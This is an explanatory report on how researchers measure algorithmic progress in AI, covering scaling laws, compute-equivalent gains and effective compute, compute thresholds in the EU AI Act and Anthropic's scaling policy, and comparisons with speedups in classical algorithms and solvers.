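# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: how fast better methods reduce the compute a capability needs

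## Training compute, scaling laws and the idea of a better algorithm

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of capability. It comes from better methods and better data, and is separate from the improvement that developers get by using more computation. Researchers have estimated its pace for image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models, usually as a factor per year. A factor of 3 means that a result that needed 3 units of computation a year ago needs 1 unit now.

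Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, collected estimates for language models in a newsletter post and found error bars ranging from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Understanding these figures requires some technical terms, most of them from language modelling.

### Training and its cost in FLOP

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. For a language model, software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, for example, split 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The model reads a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities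 with the token that actually follows and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more likely, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens.

The loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the true token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

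One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model, and a simple rule approximates it:

C = 6ND

Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 counts operations per parameter per token. Producing a prediction takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding 4. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train. A machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 33 hours.

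The rule leaves out some smaller costs, such as the extra computation that long passages require. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted the operations layer by layer for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the totals ranged from 1% below the rule's estimate to 10% above it. This error is far smaller than the disagreements over algorithmic progress.

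### How the loss falls with scale

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow, along curves called power laws, and that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers it by only about 11%.

A formula of this kind is a scaling law. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind and trained over 400 language models to fit it:

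L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and E, A, B, a and b are constants researchers estimate from the training runs. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, because even after perfect training, a small network can only approximate the patterns in text. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

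E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no amount of training can tell a model which one a particular writer chose. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text. Its value depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so losses from different datasets are not directly comparable.

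The formula's constants are less certain than its frequent use suggests. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, with exponents a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to 240 data points read off a published chart and got E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They traced the difference to rounding in the published constants and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The original team confirmed this. Another refit of the Chinchilla data, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), puts E near 1.9.

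For the 1-billion-parameter example, the two older sets of constants give the same loss, 2.53 nats (using Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values). Better training could still remove 0.84 nats of that loss according to the original constants, but 0.71 according to the refit. So a scaling law can predict losses accurately within the range of its data and still leave uncertain how much further the loss could fall.

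### Compute-optimal training

The rule C = 6ND means that a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Compute-optimal training uses the split between model size and text that gives the lowest loss for that budget. The table applies the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues to three splits of a budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for limited training data | Predicted loss |
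|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 0.22 | 0.59 | 2.63 |

The middle row, with 20 tokens per parameter, is close to the optimum. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. By the same formula, a developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter could match the loss in the bottom row with half the compute. The two runs would differ only in network size and amount of text, so a better rule for dividing compute between the two is enough to count as algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that switching to this split from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier rule cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on model size.

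Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. The rule may not explain the whole gain, since Chinchilla also used a different optimiser and a slightly different tokenizer, and the comparison rests on only two runs. Still, the gain was in the direction the formula predicted and appeared across a wide range of tests.

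The exponents explain why the ratio should stay near 20 as budgets grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out a derivation in which the best number of tokens per parameter changes with compute as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), so it is constant if a and b are equal. With the refitted exponents, it falls by about a fifth when compute grows 10,000-fold. With the original exponents, it more than doubles over the same range, which helps explain why Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, a ratio inconsistent with how the team trained Chinchilla.

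Developers often depart from the optimum on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one on far more text, because each later answer then takes less compute. Such a model uses more training compute than it needed to reach its loss. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on the training compute of released models may therefore understate how efficient the methods are.

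### What counts as a better algorithm

For any one method, a plot of capability against training compute is a rising curve. Epoch AI describes an innovation as shifting this curve to the left, which reduces the compute needed for the same capability by some factor. The shift also means that the same compute gives more capability. Multiplying training compute by this factor gives "effective compute", the subject of the next section. This simple picture assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that the factor is the same for small and large compute budgets, but for some innovations the factor varies with the budget.

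Loss falls slowly with compute, so a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Using the compute exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, if a new method lowers the loss by 5% with the same compute, the old method would need about 2.8 times as much compute to match it. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a factor of about 3 for the 1-billion-parameter example.

The innovation may be a new training procedure, a better selection of text or a new architecture, which is how the network's calculations are arranged. Three architectures come up repeatedly in the studies.

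A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the summary keeps and drops, so that information lasts over longer passages. Recurrent networks were the best language models in 2012, but according to Epoch AI's summary of the paper by Ho and colleagues, they struggled to form coherent sentences.

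The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention instead of a running summary. Attention gives the computation at each token direct access to all earlier tokens, with learned weights for how much each one matters. During training, the Transformer can process every position in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

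A mixture-of-experts model, usually a Transformer, contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 is an example. Such a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token, and only the ones it uses count towards N in C = 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues cited early evidence that the advantage of this design shrinks in very large models, but noted that the experiments had kept the number of training tokens fixed and so may have understated the benefit.

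Better data also counts as algorithmic progress here, unless the text says otherwise, because cleaner or better-chosen training text reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain may come from data, and prefers the term "software progress" because it covers data too, but "algorithmic progress" is the established term.

### From halving times to yearly factors

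Some studies report a yearly factor and others a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. If the halving time is T months, there are 12/T halvings in a year, and the yearly factor is

2^(12/T)

If the compute a capability needs halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so 3× a year corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months and 10× a year to about 3.6 months.

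| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3× | about 4,100× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 181× |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 20× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× |

The 8-month row is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models, and 5 and 14 months are the ends of their 95% confidence interval. Over five years, a 5-month halving time reduces the compute needed by about 200 times as much as a 14-month one, so a difference of a few months in halving time can mean a large difference in long-run progress. The last row matches the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, the usual yardstick for hardware progress.

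### Why the rate matters

One use for measurements of algorithmic progress is forecasting, because predicting capabilities from the growth of training budgets requires an assumption about how much each FLOP will achieve. Epoch AI gives the example of a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which originally had a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra assumed too little algorithmic progress.

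The rate also affects how long a lead lasts. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and a rival can afford only a tenth of that. If the compute needed for that capability halves every 8 months, the rival can match the model after about 27 months on the same budget. It would have to wait more than six and a half years if the halving time were 24 months, but only one year if the compute needed fell tenfold each year. This assumes that the rival learns of the better methods, which companies increasingly keep secret. The same arithmetic applies to misuse. Epoch AI raises the possibility that, soon after leading models become able to help novices develop biological weapons, novices could afford to train such models themselves.

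Law is the third area, because some rules use training compute as a proxy for capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider has extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The threshold is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under the Chinchilla rule, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have roughly 290 billion parameters and use 5.8 trillion training tokens.

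As algorithms improve, the same amount of training compute can produce a more capable model. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8 months, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3.5 × 10^24 in a year and 1.25 × 10^24 in two. Developers could then stay well below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP while training models as capable as those it first covered. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect on coverage, because it lets more developers afford training runs above the threshold.

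Article 51 of the Act tells the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to its *General FAQ*. Designation works only if someone notices the model's capabilities, whereas a provider can count its own FLOP in advance.

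It is also not obvious whether an amendment should raise or lower the threshold. To keep tracking the same level of capability, the threshold would have to fall as methods improve. But under the Act, thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", and the Commission describes the models covered as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the largest training runs keep growing, that standard could justify raising the threshold, even as less compute is needed to reach any given dangerous capability.

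## Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure the advantage of a new training method in compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new method. Effective compute uses this gain to combine the size of a training run and the quality of its methods in a single figure.

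### Defining the gain

The most precise definition comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. It compares an old algorithm, A, with a new one, A′. "Algorithm" here covers everything about training except the amount of compute, including the architecture and the split between parameters and data. The CEG is a function f such that

training with A′ on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with A on compute C.

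If f(10^20) = 4, the new algorithm needs 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP to match what the old one achieves with 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues call f the CEG function and its value at a single budget a CEG multiplier. Most studies report only a multiplier, which is enough if f is the same at every budget.

Compute here means FLOP, so using the same chips more efficiently does not count as a gain. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, shortens training but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1, even though it saves money.

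The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compared techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. These techniques improve different benchmarks, whose scores have no common unit, so they converted each improvement into training compute. They took the score of an enhanced model trained with compute C, estimated the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score, and divided C′ by C.

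Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds drawn from published results. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so they put the compute-equivalent gain on these tests above 20. This inference holds only if GPT-3 was trained efficiently, since an inefficiently trained model is easier to beat. The two models also came from different developers, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

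A technique's compute-equivalent gain can vary widely between tests. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training a language model on human demonstrations and preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training gave a gain above 3,900 for following instructions and above 130 on some other language benchmarks, but they found no gain on many more. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is therefore less valuable than a fivefold increase in training compute, which tends to improve many abilities at once.

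### Effective compute

The idea of effective compute is older than the term CEG. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, imagined scaling up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. This meant adding compute, parameters, enough data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute this would take is the effective compute of the 2018 models, and it corresponds to C′ in the calculation above:

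effective compute = training compute × CEG multiplier

Effective compute has to be stated relative to a reference algorithm, just as a price in constant dollars has to be stated relative to a base year. If a run uses 10^25 FLOP and its methods are 3 times as efficient as those of one year earlier and 9 times as efficient as those of two years earlier, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the one-year-old methods and 9 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the two-year-old methods.

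Hernandez and Brown used effective compute to combine two trends. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, and the efficiency of training image classifiers rose 25-fold (44-fold by 2019). Multiplying these gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, an estimate they called more speculative than the rest of their paper.

The 300,000 refers to the largest training runs of 2018, while the 25 refers to the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their product is correct only if methods had improved as much for the largest systems as for a six-year-old capability. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for the largest systems, partly because efficiency in machine translation had improved about 60-fold in three years.

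### Cheaper old capabilities or better new ones

A compute-equivalent gain of 10 can mean that a new method reaches an old result with a tenth of the compute, which matters most to rivals who want to catch up. It can also mean that, with the same amount of compute, the new method reaches a result that would take the old method ten times as much. This second meaning matters most for forecasts of the best models.

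Both statements are true if f is constant, but they require different values of f if the gain varies with the compute budget, as the gains from some major innovations seem to. Suppose that the gain is 10 for an old-method run of 10^20 FLOP and doubles each time the old run grows tenfold. The new method then matches the 10^20 run with 10^19 FLOP, a tenfold saving. But if the new method uses the full 10^20 FLOP, the old method would need 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP to match it, or 27 times as much. Applying the tenfold gain to the new run would therefore underestimate its effective compute by almost a factor of three.

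The opposite error can also occur when a technique speeds up small training runs but stops helping in large ones. Such a technique reduces the compute needed for old capabilities without improving the best models.

### How the slope changes the multiplier

Experiments often show an improvement in loss, which researchers then convert into compute using a scaling law. The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum E. If it falls with compute as C^−s, and a new method lowers it by a fraction r at the same compute, the old method needs m times as much compute to catch up, where

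m = (1 − r)^(−1/s)

A 5% fall in reducible loss is equivalent to multiplying compute by m = 0.95^−20, or about 2.8, if s = 0.05, but by only about 1.7 if s = 0.093.

| Exponent s | Where it comes from | Gain from a 5% fall | Gain from a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | assumed for illustration | 2.8× | 87× |
| 0.067 | LSTM, measured by Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2× | 28× |
| 0.093 | modern Transformer, measured by Gundlach and colleagues | 1.7× | 11× |
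| 0.154 | Transformer, from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | 1.4× | 4.3× |

When the curve of loss against compute is flatter, a given improvement in loss takes more compute to reach by scale alone, so a method that achieves it without extra compute has a larger compute-equivalent gain. The relevant slope is the old method's, because a developer without the new method would have to scale up the old one. Two researchers who agreed on a 20% fall in reducible loss could still report gains of 4 and 87 if they used different slopes.

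The true slope is hard to determine. Gundlach and colleagues measured theirs on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and they point out that Hoffmann and colleagues got a steeper slope using different text and a different tokenizer.

The compute equivalent of a percentage fall in loss also depends on whether the percentage refers to the total loss or only to its reducible part. For the 1-billion-parameter model in the previous section, a 5% fall in total loss was equivalent to using about 3 times the compute, even though the refitted Chinchilla formula has a steep slope of about 0.18. Only 0.71 of the model's 2.53 nats were reducible, so 5% of the total was about 18% of the reducible part.

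### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Dividing BERT's compute by DistilBERT's gives a gain of more than 30.

That calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A developer who had to train both models would use 103% of BERT's compute and save nothing. If the developer trained ten students from one teacher, the average compute per student, including a share of the teacher's, would be 13% of BERT's, and the gain would be about 8. Only a developer who already had the teacher, or could use somebody else's, would get the full saving. The calculation overstates even that saving, because DistilBERT did not quite match BERT.

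Epoch AI notes that estimates from released models usually count only the student's compute, so distillation can appear as a large efficiency gain. The same applies to a result from Davidson and colleagues, who found a gain of about 10 from fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations. They estimated that this took about 2.5% of the small model's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

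Distillation also does little to raise the highest capability available. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can reduce the compute needed to match that model, but according to Epoch AI it does not let a developer reach higher capabilities with another 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying a leading model's compute by a gain from distillation would therefore exaggerate its effective compute.

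### Abilities beyond the old method's reach

The CEG exists only if the old method could reach the new result with enough compute, and some methods plateau before they get there. If an old architecture can never get its loss below 2.0 and a new one reaches 1.95, no amount of compute closes the gap, and f is undefined at that level of performance. CEG values stop being useful well before that point because the compute required grows so quickly. With a slope of 0.093, for example, cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about 57 billion times the compute.

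Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the later AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and that a comparison with brute-force search would give an astronomical factor. In such cases they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

Such cases also affect estimates of the yearly rate. Hernandez and Brown could measure progress only from the point when AlexNet reached its accuracy, so their series leaves out the earlier advances that made AlexNet possible. They suspected that new capabilities accounted for more progress than later reductions in the compute those capabilities needed. This is plausible, but nobody ran the older systems at the necessary scale, so any estimate of how much the series omits is a guess.

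A compute multiplier makes little sense for other changes. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, includes learning from human feedback, tool use and the handling of several kinds of media among these. For example, more training compute will not enable a text-only model to read a photograph.

### Compute at the time of use

The CEG counts only training compute, but some methods work by using more compute for each answer. According to Davidson and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, has a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks but uses about ten times as much compute per answer. Using a second model to choose the best of 100 candidate solutions gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but took 200 times as much compute per answer. Reasoning models, with an estimated gain of roughly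 10, also use substantially more compute per answer.

Whether chain-of-thought prompting saves compute overall depends on how many answers the model generates. Suppose a compute-optimal model has about 90 billion parameters and took 10^24 FLOP to train, and that chain-of-thought prompting has a compute-equivalent gain of 9. Matching its performance without the prompting would require a model with three times as many parameters, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8 × 10^24 more than the smaller model. If a direct answer is 1,000 tokens long, the larger model needs about 5.5 × 10^14 FLOP per answer. The smaller model, writing ten times as much text, needs 1.8 × 10^15. The larger model would use less compute overall only after about 6 billion answers.

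For a safety assessment, the full gain may still be the right figure. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer can use 200 times the normal amount of compute to get it, because that is still tiny compared with the compute used in training.

### Training efficiency and inference prices

The price of running a model (the inference price) has also fallen quickly, and this is easily confused with progress in training. Byrnes quotes three similar figures, two of which concern training: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months and a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The third, an estimate of about 3× a year from *Price of Progress*, another paper led by Gundlach, concerns inference. *Price of Progress* uses openly available models, to limit the influence of competition on prices, and adjusts for cheaper hardware.

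Byrnes, who says he is far from an expert on the subject, argues that distillation explains most of the fall in inference costs. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, and a small model can eventually do work that used to need a large one. His explanation is consistent with how distillation works, but he doesn't measure how much of the fall it accounts for.

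Companies often train a smaller model on more text, which reduces the compute needed for inference but increases the training compute needed to reach the same loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has the same loss as one with half the parameters trained on about 48 billion tokens. The smaller model takes about 20% more compute to train, but half as much to process each token at inference. A company that switched to the smaller model could lower its prices without a better algorithm.

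The two kinds of efficiency can still improve at similar rates. For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown found efficiency doubling times of 13 and 15 months for inference and 16 and 17 months for training, though they had only a few data points for inference. They focused on training because they were more interested in which systems developers could produce than in the cost of running them.

### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

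Anthropic once used effective compute to decide when to test its Claude models for dangerous capabilities. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to its changelog, version 2.0 (October 2024) set the interval between comprehensive assessments at a 4× increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The time limit had been three months, but the company found that this pushed its teams to test often at the expense of quality.

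Like the EU's threshold, a trigger based on training compute alone would not account for better algorithms. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 3× a year, training compute would take about 15 months to grow fourfold, but effective compute would take less than 8. The fourfold increase in effective compute would take 11 months if algorithmic efficiency grew 1.5× a year and 5 months if it grew 10×, so the testing date depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The six-month limit meant that a low estimate of that rate could not postpone testing indefinitely. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *anthropic rewrote its rsp* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either limit had passed, and would have preferred a firm commitment to test at least every six months.

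The earlier policy also called for a 6× scaling buffer, a safety margin between current models and a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. Using the buffer required knowing which abilities would appear after a sixfold increase, and a scaling law for loss does not predict them.

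Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, no longer uses effective compute as a trigger. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

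The idea of effective compute still appears in a footnote about the automation of AI research, which multiplies a 3× increase in compute by a 3× improvement in algorithmic efficiency to get a 9× "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would give about 81× in the same period. Outsiders can check whether a report appears on time, but they could not check a trigger that depended on Anthropic's own figures for compute and efficiency. However, Anthropic now uses its judgement, with no numerical threshold, to decide whether a new model needs an earlier analysis.

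## How fast algorithms improve in classical computing

For many textbook problems, researchers can work out on paper how the number of operations in an algorithm grows with the size of the input, n. This growth is called the algorithm's asymptotic complexity. Bubble sort, for example, sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and the number of operations grows in proportion to n^2. Merge sort divides the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, and the number of operations grows in proportion to n log n.

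| Items to sort | n^2 | n log n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 |

At a billion operations per second, sorting a million items would take about 17 minutes with bubble sort and a fiftieth of a second with merge sort. The gain from switching grows with the number of items, from about 100-fold for a thousand to about 50,000-fold for a million. These estimates leave out constant factors. If merge sort needed ten times as much work per step, the gains would fall to about 10-fold and 5,000-fold.

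### A survey of 113 problems

In 2010, the US president's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021) pointed out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the evidence for this came only from linear solvers, and they assembled a much broader sample of algorithms.

They used the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science programmes to choose 11 fields, then took one textbook per field for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They drew 113 problems from these 57 textbooks, choosing those the textbook writers considered important. For each problem, they searched the research literature for every algorithm that solves it, and called the set a family. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic complexity. On average, a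 family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on the first one.

Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even for large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because researchers replaced exponential-time algorithms with ones whose running time grows much more slowly as inputs get larger. Exponential algorithms are often unusable even for inputs of size n = 100, so no realistic improvement in hardware could have had the same effect.

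Sherry and Thompson compared each family with a standard benchmark of processor performance. The result depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family beats hardware only when n reaches about a trillion.

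A yearly average also doesn't show how unevenly the gains arrive. The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first algorithm, in 1977, took time proportional to n^3 for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 a series of improvements had reduced this to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain, which the Computing Community Consortium (2024) compared with a gain of about 30,000-fold from 30 years of hardware improvements. The scaling has not improved since 1982 and cannot, because any algorithm has to read the whole list.

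Large constant factors could undermine these results if improved algorithms tended to have them. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing fuller operation counts for 65% of the families and found nearly identical improvements. The best-known exception is fast matrix multiplication, where the constants are so large that the algorithms with the lowest complexity are impractical. The check may have missed similar cases, since operations are hardest to count in complicated algorithms.

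### Linear and integer programming

Asymptotic complexity is less informative for problems where every known exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Programs for these problems can still become much faster in practice, so researchers measure progress by running old and new versions.

Linear programming finds the best value of a quantity such as profit, subject to limits on things like labour and materials, when all the relationships are linear. Mixed-integer linear programming also requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, such as a number of lorries, which usually makes the problem much harder. Companies sell programs called solvers for both.

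*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from both ends of this period on the same modern computer, using the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. An old solver ran about 20 times as fast on the modern computer as on a Pentium III, so better algorithms and hardware together gave speed-ups of about 180 times on linear problems and 1,000 times on mixed-integer ones. Algorithms increased speed by about 12% per year on linear problems and 22% on mixed-integer ones, compared with 16% from hardware.

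A mixed-integer solver splits a problem into a tree of smaller problems, and most of the gain comes from new techniques that reduce the number it has to examine. In one test problem, this number fell from 687,056 to 915. The running time fell from 411 seconds to 0.03 seconds, which includes the gain from newer hardware.

Other estimates for mixed-integer programming are thousands of times higher. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that some solvers had roughly doubled in speed each year, based on tests of CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007. Hernandez and Brown cite a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, which compounds to a speedup of about 680,000 times. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a 780,000-fold speedup from 1991 to 2015, alongside a 570,000-fold speedup from hardware.

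The treatment of unsolved problems probably explains much of the gap. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations solved within 24 hours. In their main benchmark set, 149 of 240 problems were too hard for every old solver, while the new ones typically solved them in less than two minutes. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken, so the overall speed-up depends on the time a researcher assigns to each failure. Using the time limit gives a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Using 100 times the 24-hour limit gives 8,125.

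The same difficulty affects the CPLEX figures. Sixteen annual doublings would make the 2007 version about 65,000 times as fast as the 1991 version, but a direct comparison cited by Koch and colleagues found an average factor of 68. That is likely to be far too low, because the 1991 version solved 15% of the problems within the time limit. The larger figure is also uncertain if it comes from multiplying the gains between successive versions, because this assumes that gains on problems one version could solve carry over to problems it couldn't.

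The rate of improvement also depends on the period. In other direct tests, CPLEX became about 12 times as fast between 1997 and 2002 but only 4.7 times as fast in the following decade, although the problems differed. Koch and colleagues' 22% a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for problems that were already solvable in 2001, but too low for the field as a whole.

Newer hardware makes it harder to separate gains in hardware from gains in algorithms. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver in 2020 that used graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train most neural networks. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a linear programming solver built for GPUs. An old solver gains nothing from a GPU, and a method designed for GPUs loses much of its advantage without one, so part of the speed-up comes from using the new method and the new hardware together.

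### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested this interaction directly. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuit designs, among other things. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

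| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. But if a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group succeeds, both combinations solved 124 problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

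By that second measure, the old solvers on the old computer solved 87 problems. Better hardware alone added 37, better algorithms alone added 37, and both together added 111. Because the gains reinforce each other, there is no unique way to divide the total between hardware and algorithms. One reason for the interaction may be that developers tune solvers for the computers of their day. The winner of a 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the other two new solvers each solved more.

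The choice of problems may favour the new solvers. Developers had often tuned their programs on this benchmark set, but its problems come from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, too late for the old solvers' developers to have used them.

### Progress across six domains

Grace looked for patterns across SAT solving, games such as chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (including integer programming) and machine learning. She concluded that in many of these areas, algorithmic gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains.

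Her SAT data come from competitions between 2007 and 2011. She summarizes the improvement as 5 to 15% a year, but her detailed tables show faster progress. Solving times fell by 19% a year for industrial and handcrafted problems, and by 12 or 29% for random ones, depending on whether she used the quicker or the slower problems of each type. Times generally fell faster for harder problems. Among the industrial and handcrafted problems, they fell by 24% a year for those that initially took over 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that took less than a second.

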